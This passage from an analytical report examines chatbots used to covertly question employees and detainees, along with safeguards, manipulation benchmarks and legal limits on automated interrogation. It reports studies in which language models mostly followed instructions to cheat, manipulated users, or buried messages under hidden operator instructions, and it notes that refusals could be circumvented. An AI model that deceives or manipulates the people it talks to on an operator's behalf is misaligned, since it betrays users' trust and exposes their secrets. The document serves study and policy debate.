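Even if the chatbot succeeded in only one of its 2,500 completed conversations (0.04 per cent), it would obtain one secret, the same number as the human. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured how often a chatbot obtains a secret that could ruin someone.

Whether a chatbot is cheaper than a human questioner depends on whom it replaces. The Chinese lender's callers earned about 5,000 yuan a month, or roughly $33 per working day. At that wage, a human who got one secret a day would be cheaper than the chatbot running on Opus 5.5. Romance-scam bosses reached a similar conclusion about trafficked workers. An operator who used a commercial interviewing platform at $20 per completed conversation, the fee in Deng and colleagues' study, would pay $2,000 per secret, which is more than the professional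 would cost. Only operators who build the chatbot themselves can get the very low prices. Voice costs more than text, at $1.50 for half an hour on OpenAI's service plus the charge for the model behind it.

The number of false answers also grows. If 2 per cent of those who finish invent something to end the conversation, the operator receives 50 false secrets along with the 25 true ones and must work out which are which. eWeek reports that recruiters in the hiring trial took about twice as long to review notes from the AI's interviews as from human ones. Some of the labour that automation saves is therefore spent on review.

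An operator with few targets gains little from being able to question many people at once. Dana's employer has only a few people to question about the leak, and a stranger's confession to something else would not help. But the employer could question the same person repeatedly. If each conversation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, daily conversations for a year would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). The chances would not be independent, because someone who has refused a hundred times is probably unusually determined, so the true figure would be lower, but it might still be high enough to tempt an employer.

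### A machine without an oath

*Drone-Ethics Briefing* (Lin, 2011) is based on a talk the philosopher Patrick Lin gave at an event hosted by In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. Lin argued that robots could remove an ethical obstacle to harsh interrogation. Doctors who monitor a suspect's vital signs during such an interrogation are in conflict with their duty to do no harm, but a robot could do the monitoring without having taken the Hippocratic oath. Lin adds in *My CIA briefing on robot ethics* that such a robot "creates new dilemmas of its own".

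Armies usually give robots work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. Lin proposed a fourth D, "the ability to act with dispassion", as quoted in *David, Goliath and Robots* (2011). In *I, Spy Robot*, Lin and Ford write that dispassion makes robots well suited to interrogation and even torture, since they could administer injections or inflict pain in a more controlled way.

Lin's robot resolves the doctor's conflict by removing the doctor. This doesn't benefit the prisoner, who loses someone with a professional duty to object. The conflict was useful because it gave at least one person in the room a reason to stop the questioning.

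Part of the argument doesn't apply to chatbots, because they cannot give injections. The point about professional duties does apply, because counsellors and nurses have such duties and software that imitates a counsellor does not. It's less clear that a chatbot would be dispassionate. It has no adrenaline, but it matches the style of the conversation, which may be hostile. The CIA's program Analiza responded defensively when it detected hostility.

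Lin and Ford also doubted that robots would soon be able to gain an agent's confidence, which takes humour and other social skills. That prediction now looks wrong, since volunteers in the week-long WhatsApp experiment trusted an AI partner more than a human one.

### Whether a captive could plead with it

In its report on Analiza, Vice raised the related worry that a prisoner whose captor is a machine has "no one to plead with", and that illegal detention could continue with very little human involvement. A human interrogator who sees a prisoner crying may stop for the night, fetch water or begin to doubt the accusation. This argument rests on what people sometimes do, and no experiment has measured how often interrogators show mercy or how much prisoners gain from it.

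However, *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models negotiating with debtors tended to concede more than human negotiators did. A prisoner might therefore win concessions more easily from a chatbot than from a hardened officer. But the researchers considered this leniency a fault and added software to improve the models' decisions. The Chinese lender's AI had a built-in limit and could give a borrower only until the end of the day.

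The company decides in advance how lenient an automated questioner may be. Mercy often means breaking a rule, as when a guard lets a prisoner make a forbidden phone call. A model may also depart from its instructions, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. Neither the guard's leniency nor the model's is dependable, but an operator who discovers a model's leniency can replace the model everywhere at once.

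The worry is stronger if the chatbot is the only one listening. A prisoner who can ask for a human officer, and get one, still has someone to plead with. But if the officer sees only a summary that leaves out the pleading, the prisoner may have been better off with a bad-tempered human interrogator, who would at least have heard it.

### Losing the people who might refuse

Organisations that mistreat people usually need staff to do it, and some staff refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when software takes their place. In one task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent to report for them, and the researchers gave the same kinds of instructions to people and to language models. In a second task, participants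 could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross.

Human agents followed about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat outright, although refusing cost them money. The language models followed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. In the die task, three of the four models still mostly cheated after a general reminder about honesty. In the tax task, reminders attached to each request made every model except Llama mostly honest. An explicit ban on misreporting, also attached to each request, worked best in both tasks, but a provider cannot write a separate ban for every possible abuse.

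This is the best evidence that automation removes a human check, though it concerns petty cheating, not interrogation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. People also refuse less often when an authority figure is present, as Milgram's obedience experiments showed. A prison officer who depends on the salary and has a superior nearby may be less willing to refuse than an online volunteer who stands to lose a few cents.

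An operator who replaces most human interrogators with a chatbot also removes most of the people who might report abuse. A large staff is hard to keep quiet, even if most of them obey. Suppose 50 interrogators each question ten people a day, getting through 10,000 prisoners in 20 days. If each interrogator has a 5 per cent chance of reporting abuse, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If two technicians ran a chatbot instead, each with the same 5 per cent chance, the figure would be about 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the 5 per cent is invented and the calculation ignores colleagues' influence on one another.

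### Who is responsible

Automation can also let people avoid knowing exactly what they have ordered. In Köbis and colleagues' first experiments, about 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from cheating without having to describe it. Dana's manager similarly asked the chatbot to find out what people know and left the method to the software.

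Other people may blame such a manager less. The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that observers may judge people more leniently after a bad outcome if those people delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. The paper calls this an early step, and one laboratory study is weak evidence of how the public would judge an interrogation.

Lin and Ford ask whether responsibility for a robot's actions lies with the robot, its operator or its programmer, and whether manufacturers will demand a release from liability. An operator who sets a chatbot to extract secrets chooses the target, writes the instructions and receives the answers, and is no less responsible for using software. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody requested the tactic that did the harm. For example, a provider may have trained a model for engagement without foreseeing its use on employees,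 while the employer wanted answers and never read the transcripts. Each can then blame the other and may be partly right.

### The case for preferring a machine

American police once routinely beat suspects, and guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo Bay. Lin and Ford argue that robot guards would eliminate this kind of abuse because robots do not act from malice, hatred or fear. A chatbot will not hit a prisoner who insults it or seek revenge for a friend's death. The argument is persuasive for violence that begins with anger, but it doesn't cover cruelty ordered by superiors, such as the CIA's use of sleep deprivation and waterboarding. A machine without anger could carry out those orders just as well.

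Everything an automated questioner says is also easy to record. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A lawyer could read the machine's instructions as well as the transcript, and so learn what the questioning was meant to achieve. Even a video of a human interrogation may not reveal that. But the operator normally holds these records, so they protect the prisoner only if audit rules let an outsider obtain them and prevent the operator from deleting them.

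A machine can refuse an unlawful order if its makers build it to. Lin and Ford discuss a robot that is ordered to fire on a house but detects that the people inside are not combatants. If a chatbot were trained to refuse to threaten detainees, every copy would refuse, and no commander could bribe it or threaten its family. In principle this is a stronger safeguard than relying on an officer's courage. But the results on cheating show that older models were far from providing it, and an operator can also choose a model without such training.

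A chatbot has no physical power of its own, so a prisoner has less to fear from the software than from the institution that uses it. This offers little reassurance, because the prisoner is already in that institution's custody.

The most practical advantage may be that people find a machine easier to refuse. In Guven and colleagues' study, everyone used the same interface, but only students talking to the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total. Borrowers broke promises to an AI more readily than promises to a person. Social discomfort helps keep people answering questions they would rather avoid, and a machine seems to cause less of it. But the students lost nothing by skipping a question, whereas a detainee who skips one may lose a phone call, even if refusing a chatbot causes little discomfort.

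## Safeguards in the design, testing and operation of chatbots

Several parties could have stopped Dana's manager from using the wellbeing chatbot to interrogate her. The developer could have trained the model to refuse the manager's instructions, the provider could have detected them, or the company could have told Dana what the chatbot was trying to find out. Each of these safeguards helps in some conditions. The best-known safeguard, a label saying that the speaker is an AI, does little for people who already know that.

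### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse when an operator tells it to deceive or threaten the people it talks to. This protects even targets who suspect nothing. Some models do refuse. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, for example, it mostly argued against them.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on a task that resembles Dana's case. The models sorted a product manager's email under hidden instructions from the company, which discouraged them from passing on messages about one topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers measured how much more often each model buried important messages on that topic than on others. Anthropic's Claude showed almost no difference, even when its instructions openly permitted manipulation. When the other five models had the same permission, the difference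 exceeded 25 percentage points for four of them. Developers can evidently train a model to side with the user against the operator, but most of these developers had not done so reliably.

Zhan and colleagues showed that refusals could be circumvented in every model in their trial. Often an operator does not need to circumvent them, because the questions seem harmless. Asking whether something at work is on Dana's mind is normal for a wellbeing chatbot, and the conversation alone does not show who will read the answer. A model that avoided all such questions would be useless for counselling.

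### Testing for manipulation before release

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 660 prompts written to provoke six "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests. The patterns include dishonest flattery, posing as a person, favouring the developer's own products, and "sneaking", in which the model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. The researchers collected 9,240 replies from 14 models and had three of those models judge each one.

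On average, 48 per cent of the replies showed the pattern that the prompt was designed to elicit. The rate ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the larger Llama 3. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79 per cent, and flattery the least common, at 13 per cent. Using three judges was sensible, because the Gemini judge flagged Gemini models for favouring Google's products less often than the other judges did.

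All 14 models that DarkBench tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. They also overstate how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to elicit them. DarkBench can reveal undesirable behavior that comes from a developer's training, but it reveals little about how a model behaves under an operator's instructions, because it uses single prompts and no system prompt.

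*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gives the model a hidden objective and a longer conversation. It had 13 models talk to a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, in 1,000 scenarios of four exchanges each. GPT-4o also judged the models, rating 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10 based on each model's private reasoning as well as its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower than these four although it is about as capable, so developers do not have to give up capability to get an honest model. DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed sharply with its system prompt, so a low score under one operator's instructions is weak evidence of how it will behave under another's.

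Researchers can test manipulation on simulated users at low cost and without harming anyone, but simulated users may not react as people do. In Yue and colleagues' test, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly associated with simulated users giving way. In Google DeepMind's experiments with real people, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence. The model they tested also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Simulations can show which tactics a model might use, but they are a poor guide to how much harm those tactics would do.

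Another kind of test checks whether a model attempts to persuade someone of something harmful, such as joining a terrorist group, regardless of whether the attempt succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) presents one called AttemptPersuadeEval. Such tests suit topics on which an experiment with real people would be unethical.

### How Google DeepMind's test is scored

Akbulut and colleagues' propensity score is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of the eight manipulative tactics on the researchers' list. Suppose the model sends a participant six replies. One appeals to fear, another appeals to both fear and guilt, and the other four use none of the tactics. The score is two out of six, or 33 per cent, because a reply that uses two tactics counts only once. A second model classifies the replies, and the researchers checked its classifications against more than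 5,400 annotations by crowd workers.

The efficacy score, which measures the model's success, uses people's ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants who start on the opposite side from the model count as persuaded only if they cross the midpoint. The rest count if their view becomes stronger. If the model argues in favour of a policy, four participants might be scored like this:

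| Rating before | Rating after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65 | Flipped |
| 30 | 45 | Not flipped, despite a 15-point rise |
| 60 | 70 | Strengthened |
| 60 | 55 | Not strengthened |

The researchers then compare the model with the one-sided cards that another group read. Suppose 30 of 100 opponents flipped after talking to the model, and 20 of 100 after reading the cards. The odds of flipping are 30 to 70 with the model and 20 to 80 with the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means a larger share of opponents flipped with the model than with the cards. The researchers also calculate similar ratios for actions, such as giving up part of a bonus.

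This method measures real people's choices, but it is coarse. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a success for the model, while someone who moves from 10 to 45 doesn't. The result also depends on the cards. The cards in the health experiment, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model looked weak on health.

A good test result in one country or task may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in a sales conversation.

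No single test can clear a model for every use. It is better to test the operator's finished chatbot, with its system prompt and in its intended setting, than the model alone. But a dishonest operator will either not test for manipulation or use the tests to make the chatbot more manipulative.

### What the companies forbid and what they track

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models for fraud or deceptive impersonation. A provider can close an account for breaking its policy, as OpenAI did with the romance-scam networks, but only after it notices the abuse. Dana's manager might not think the policy applied, since he would probably describe his changes as an internal inquiry.

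Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Both values would weigh against secretly questioning Dana. Under the spec, models should also treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, so a model has to recognise when an operator's instructions work against the user. Only tests can show how closely a model follows the spec.

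The two companies with the most explicit positions on manipulation as a large-scale danger have taken different approaches. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which governs the release of models with dangerous capabilities. The company said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which concern a specific class of severe harms, and that it would instead rely on the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

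Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the threshold, which it calls exploratory, to models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, which could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must decide that safeguards such as safety training, monitoring and checks on users have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

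Google DeepMind reached a different decision from OpenAI, but its reasoning is similar. It also considers manipulation slower to cause harm than some other dangers and thinks society can defend itself, so it recommends only moderate security for models capable of it. OpenAI's position is defensible because a false belief can be corrected in a way that a chemical attack cannot. But Google DeepMind's threshold has the practical advantage of obliging the company to measure manipulation before release.

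The framework lets the company take into account, when judging whether a risk is acceptable, that a rival's model is equally capable and less protected, so one careless developer can lower the standard for others. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. Its threshold for severe, large-scale harm would also never apply to an employer questioning a single team.

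### Watching operators, and the models nobody can watch

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can look for operators who misuse it. Zhan and colleagues recommend auditing the online stores where people share custom chatbots. OpenAI's store alone held more than three million of them, and some could send what users typed to outside companies. Reviewers could catch a system prompt that openly tells a chatbot to ask for personal data, but they would have more trouble catching one that describes the same questions as a form of care.

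This kind of monitoring does not work for openly downloadable models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer receives no record of the conversations, has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. Google DeepMind's framework warns that releasing the weights may also let people remove the model's safeguards. A prison service or a criminal gang could therefore run an interrogation chatbot without any provider seeing the conversations.

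Running downloadable models locally can also protect privacy. Zhan and colleagues ran them on their university's own computers so that participants' personal details would not reach an outside company. Requiring every conversation to pass through a large provider would make some abuses easier to detect, but it would also give a few companies even more of people's private information.

### Whether labels and warnings work

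In a July 2026 experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different on-screen notices. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim.

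The label probably failed because people knew without it that they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of every group knew this, and 29.5 per cent of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an earlier experiment with written messages, found that nearly 95 per cent of people who saw a label naming an AI or human author believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

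Labels identifying a chatbot as AI matter more when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human. AI sales callers lost most of their sales when they said at the start that they were AI. A label would also ruin an undercover police persona or a romance scam, so scammers will not use one. An honest operator can add a label easily, and it is worth having as long as nobody mistakes it for protection against persuasion.

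The fuller notice, which revealed the chatbot's purpose, halved the effect. It also made people judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, which gives operators a reason to avoid such notices. Dana's manager, whose plan relied on secrecy, would not have volunteered one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the notice's effect may fade as people get used to it, and that it depends on what the operator chooses to report. They argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

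Knowing about a sales pitch may protect people less than knowing about a political one. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not significantly affect whether they chose them. This may be because shoppers can know that a book is sponsored and still find it appealing. The notice also disclosed only that the chatbot would promote some books, not the instructions it was following.

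Warnings during the conversation have given more encouraging results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some were shown the names of the chatbot's tactics and its hidden incentives on screen as they talked. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than other participants' did.

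In a pilot by Smith and colleagues, the 12 participants read short tags under the chatbot's messages but mostly ignored a detailed side panel. One participant had felt that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the tags made it clearer. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers built both the manipulative chatbot and the system that exposed it. Manipulation would be harder to expose in a chatbot that someone else had built for an unknown purpose.

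In a smaller study, *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool, separate from the chatbot, that monitors a conversation and alerts the user through an animated dog when it detects one of five dark patterns. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. People without the tool followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent.

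Briefing people about dark patterns beforehand had no significant effect. Interrupting them at the same moments and making them write a response also had no significant effect, although that group's rate of 63 per cent was not clearly different from the rate with simple warnings. The study split 150 people into five groups, so it could easily have missed smaller benefits.

People resisted manipulation more but did not get better at spotting it. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged one correctly. Participants followed the chatbot most often when it flattered them (77 per cent of the time) and flagged flattery least often (4 per cent). Asking users whether they noticed anything wrong is therefore a poor way to check a chatbot for manipulation.

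Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a downloadable model as their detector, so a later version could run on the user's own device without sending the conversation anywhere. That would suit someone using a shopping website but not a detainee, who cannot install anything on the jailer's terminal.

None of these experiments tested whether a notice makes people reveal less. In the closest evidence, Zhan and colleagues found that far fewer people disclosed anything on a form where every answer was marked optional than to a malicious chatbot. This suggests that marking each personal question as optional, with a button to skip it, would reduce disclosure more than a general privacy warning at the start.

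Zhan and colleagues propose alerts that show people what a chatbot has collected, and software that catches personal details before they are sent. This software would recognise a phone number more easily than a story about a disapproving mother, and a model can also infer facts that nobody stated. The researchers therefore argue that developers and providers, rather than users, should be mainly responsible for protecting personal information.

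### Limits on data, breaks and a way out

A wellbeing service can make confessions harder to misuse by not storing them, by deleting conversations after a short time, or by keeping them where managers cannot read them. Limiting memory may also reduce what people reveal, since they tend to tell more to a chatbot that recalls earlier sessions. But Dana would then have to explain her troubles again each night, and she values the chatbot partly because she does not have to.

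The evidence for session breaks is indirect. Chatbots encouraged dependence less often when Wei and colleagues removed the chatbots' earlier replies from view. A break that starts a fresh conversation might have a similar effect, but a pause that keeps the history might not. Breaks would not prevent attachment, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial attachment grew with only five to ten minutes of conversation a day. Neither study tested breaks directly.

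A chatbot should also let people end a conversation without pressuring them to stay. Developers can check this by sending it several hundred farewells and reading the replies. The wellbeing app Flourish passed this test when De Freitas and colleagues tried it. But even if the chatbot lets people leave, its operator could still penalize them for doing so. When the operator is an employer, staff are free to leave only if the employer cannot see who left, or has given them good reason to believe that it will not act on that information.

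Human supervision is a traditional answer to all of these problems. David Luxton's 2014 paper on artificial care providers observed that professional codes of ethics did not yet cover such systems, and recommended updating the codes and designing ethical limits into the software. He later advised having a person ready to help users in danger, which gives users someone to appeal to. To protect a target like Dana, a supervisor must be able to read what the chatbot said and stop it without the manager's permission. A supervisor who reports to the manager and reads only summaries would catch little besides technical faults. None of the studies of manipulation described so far tested whether a supervisor would step in.

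### What clinicians can ask

A doctor or therapist may be the first outsider to learn that a chatbot has become important to someone. *AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, September 2026) suggests psychiatric interview questions about which systems a patient uses, why, how attached the patient has become, whether the chatbot has affected the patient's beliefs or safety, and how it affects daily life. Clinicians can also ask what personal or medical information the patient has shared, and whether it concerned other people.

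Such questions could reveal nightly chatbot use that has displaced a sister's phone calls, or a chatbot's influence on someone's decision to stop a medicine. Hudon and colleagues say that the framework is neither a screening instrument nor a validated test, and that its safety questions cannot replace an ordinary assessment of suicide risk. They developed it from the literature and did not formally study whether it helps.

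It also depends on the patient being in care, and a patient cannot report an aim that the operator has hidden. Dana would probably describe her chatbot as kind. A clinician might help her more by asking who provides it and whether the employer can read the messages than by asking only how it makes her feel.

### Keeping records without exposing people

An outsider who wants to prove that a chatbot manipulated someone needs a record of what it said, but that record also contains whatever the person confided. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes chatbot conversations as more intimate than search queries and more extensive than social media posts. It also reports that ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations used by researchers, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

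Removing names is not enough to make a conversation anonymous. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial had agreed that the researchers might share anonymised conversations, but the researchers decided against publishing them. They could blank out an address, but they could not do the same with all the biographical details. Someone may be identifiable from the combination of a promotion, a popular online course, a recent move into industry and the year they finished a doctorate.

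The operator can partly resolve the conflict by handling different records differently. A permanent, dated log of every system prompt, every change to it and everyone who opened the answers would have exposed Dana's manager without including anything Dana wrote. The operator could encrypt the conversations, keep them for a shorter time, and give an independent auditor access and Dana a copy. Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations without people reading the messages, as Anthropic's researchers did with 1.5 million conversations. This shows how common a problem is, but it may not help an individual who needs evidence.

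An auditor who sees only a log of a chatbot's instructions would miss harm that no one instructed it to cause. A chatbot might learn during training to discourage users from ending conversations, or it might praise a witness's mistaken answer, with nothing suspicious in its system prompt. The auditor therefore needs at least some of the conversations, and the operator must not select them or hold the only copy.

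How much of a conversation is stored should depend on who could use the record against the person. Users of a voluntary health app can keep their own copy to support a complaint, and a large central archive mostly creates a risk of theft or subpoena. In custody, keeping a full transcript is better. Deleting it would protect the questioners more than the prisoner, because they already have the answers, while the prisoner may later have to show that a confession followed forty repetitions of the same question.

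## Legal limits on automated manipulation and questioning

A prisoner who can prove how a chatbot extracted a confession still needs a court willing to exclude that confession. The rules on police questioning and torture predate chatbots, but most of them cover what the state does to a person, so they can apply when the state uses software to question someone. Rules on manipulation by companies are much newer, and several took effect in 2025 and 2026.

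### Spoken confessions to a machine

In a 2012 working paper on the United States and Canada, Thomasen argued that courts might admit a confession made to a machine if the police had followed the limits that apply to human interrogators. Either the officers or the machine would have to tell a suspect in custody about the rights to silence and a lawyer. The machine could not use threats, promises or oppression. Thomasen doubts that a confession would be inadmissible only because people may open up more readily to a machine, since both countries already allow interrogators some psychological persuasion.

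Thomasen also suggested that designers could prevent the machine from making threats. That was plausible for a kiosk with a fixed list of questions. But a language model generates its replies during the conversation, so a court would need the transcript to know whether those replies broke the rules.

Canadian law gives police considerable room to keep questioning a suspect who does not want to talk. In a 2007 case that Thomasen cites, a suspect said eighteen times that he did not want to talk, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police had not violated his rights by continuing to question him. A chatbot could ask hundreds of times, though at some point a judge would probably consider that oppression. In the United States, police must generally stop questioning a suspect in custody once the suspect clearly claims the right to silence.

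The United States and Canada also differ on undercover questioning. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed an undercover officer posing as a fellow prisoner to question a suspect without any warning, because someone who thinks he is talking to a cellmate does not feel the pressure of a police interview. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in the same year that an undercover officer may not actively draw information out of a detained suspect who has chosen to stay silent. These rulings would presumably also apply to AI personas like those sold to American police.

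### When sensors read the body

Thomasen worries more about machines that monitor a suspect's body during the conversation. Suppose a kiosk shows a suspect pictures of a knife, a gun and a brick, and records which one makes the suspect's pupils widen. If nobody but the killer could know which weapon was used, the reaction is incriminating even though the suspect has said nothing. Thomasen argues that recording it may be both a search and a compelled admission.

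In constitutional law, a search is a state intrusion on something that a person can reasonably expect to keep private. Thomasen's nearest precedent is the sniffer dog, which detects what an officer cannot and decides for itself whether to react. Canadian courts treat a dog's sniff as a search, partly because people cannot smell the drugs. By the same reasoning, Canadians could expect privacy in bodily reactions that only a sensor can pick up.

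In 1983, the US Supreme Court held that a dog sniffing luggage in a public place is not a search, because the sniff reveals only whether contraband is present. Thomasen responds that a machine that asks questions can reveal far more than a dog, because it can ask about anything.

The two courts swapped positions on cameras that measure the heat coming from a house. The US court ruled that using one was a search, while the Canadian court ruled that it was not, because the blurred image revealed so little about life inside. Thomasen thinks that reactions showing what a person knows reveal much more than heat does. But the US ruling covers only technology that the public does not generally use, so people could lose this protection if such sensors became common.

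The argument about compelled admissions depends on the difference between testimony and physical evidence. The right to silence protects statements, including a nod, but police can take blood or DNA without violating it. Thomasen argues that an involuntary sign of recognition has the same content as the words "I recognize the weapon", and that the suspect can no longer choose whether to say them. This argument has some support in a 1966 blood-test case, in which the US Supreme Court remarked that a lie-detector test measures the body but is meant to elicit responses that are essentially testimonial.

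The best objection comes from the same case, in which the remark about lie detectors was an aside and the court's decision let the police use the blood. Another court could treat a widening pupil as physical evidence too, since the person asserts nothing by it and someone else has to interpret it. Thomasen's argument also assumes that sensors can reliably reveal what people know, but neither AVATAR nor iBorderCtrl has been shown to do so in the field, and it is hard to call a reading an admission if it is close to a guess.

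On balance, the argument is persuasive for the test with the knife, gun and brick, which is designed to extract an answer, but weaker for a machine that only rates someone as tense. Unreliable readings can do harm even if they are kept out of court. American and Canadian courts exclude polygraph results, but police can still tell a suspect that he failed, and some suspects then confess.

Thomasen recommends using such machines only on people who waive their rights, who might include innocent suspects hoping to clear themselves. Consent is the weak point of this proposal, because a detainee may agree to the sensors only for fear that refusing will look like guilt. Designers could leave out tests of hidden knowledge, and legislators should decide what to allow before anyone deploys the machines. Legislators should also consider that a refugee may have to deceive border guards to escape a repressive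 country.

Most chatbots only read text and have no such sensors. Under Thomasen's analysis they fall under the more permissive rules for spoken confessions.

### Whether a machine can torture

Article 1 of the UN Convention Against Torture, adopted in 1984, defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as obtaining information or a confession. A public official must inflict the suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. War and public emergencies do not justify torture. The convention also obliges states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. Because the definition includes mental suffering, a chatbot's words could form part of torture, although few conversations would cause severe suffering without isolation, exhaustion or a credible threat.

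McAllister argued in 2017 that autonomous interrogators would expose a gap in the legal definition of torture. A crime usually requires a guilty act and a guilty mind, but if a machine inflicts the pain, any intention belongs to a person elsewhere. Officials might escape punishment by saying that the machine has no mind and so intended nothing. If people come to think of machines as having intentions, officials might instead escape punishment by blaming a "rogue" machine.

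She takes the risk seriously because American officials have already exploited the word "intentionally". When the United States ratified the convention in 1994, it declared that torture must be "specifically intended" to cause severe pain or suffering. In 2002, government lawyers used that wording to argue that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain did not commit torture unless causing that pain was his precise objective. Under that reading, an interrogator who wanted information could claim that the pain was incidental.

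McAllister argues that two existing ways of holding people responsible are inadequate. Product liability would punish the manufacturer with a fine that its insurer might pay. Command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders answer for crimes they knew or should have known about, is hard to apply to software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

She proposes an additional protocol to the convention. It would define torture by machine according to what happened to the victim, regardless of what the machine or its operator intended, and hold people liable when the abuse was foreseeable. It would also cover using a machine's presence as a threat. People who understand the technology would help draft the protocol, and governments would have to meet periodically to check that the wording still fits the technology.

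A simple case suggests the gap is narrower than McAllister fears. Suppose a prison director lets a chatbot control the lights in a cell and tells it to get a name by any means. The chatbot keeps the prisoner awake for five days. The director chose the goal and supplied the means. If he had set a dog on the prisoner instead, no court would ask whether the dog had criminal intent. McAllister herself cites an international ruling that a person who gives an order, aware of a substantial likelihood that it will lead to a crime, has accepted the crime. The convention also requires states to criminalise complicity in torture.

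The case is harder if the director only told the chatbot to ask about an escape plan, and nobody foresaw what it would do with the lights. The first night may then be an accident. If a guard reads the log the next morning and leaves the system running, officials have acquiesced. But if no official intended, foresaw or noticed the severe suffering, prosecutors might not be able to convict anyone of torture, even though the state would still have failed to protect the prisoner.

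A foreseeability rule would help in that remaining case, because officials could no longer avoid liability by staying ignorant. Dropping the intent requirement altogether goes too far, since a genuine malfunction could then count as torture. McAllister correctly replies to people who think the convention is already sufficient that it failed to restrain human interrogators. But that failure is a better argument for enforcement than for a new text, because lawyers who found a way around the existing ban could look for a way around a new one.

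The requirement of official involvement is a much larger limit for most misuse of chatbots. An employer or criminal gang that torments someone through a chatbot is outside the convention's definition unless officials take part or knowingly allow it. Prosecutors have to use ordinary criminal law on threats, blackmail or assault in these cases.

### A standard for interviewing

The Méndez Principles are international guidelines on how officials should question people. Experts led by Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, published them in 2021 as an alternative to coercive interrogation. Under the six principles, interviewing should be based on science, law and ethics, and should aim for accurate information while the interviewee's legal safeguards are in force. Interviewers should be specifically trained, and should recognise and respond to vulnerability. Institutions should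 be open and accountable, and governments should put all of this into national law and practice. The principles apply to interviews of witnesses and victims as well as suspects, and to intelligence officers as well as police, but they are not binding.

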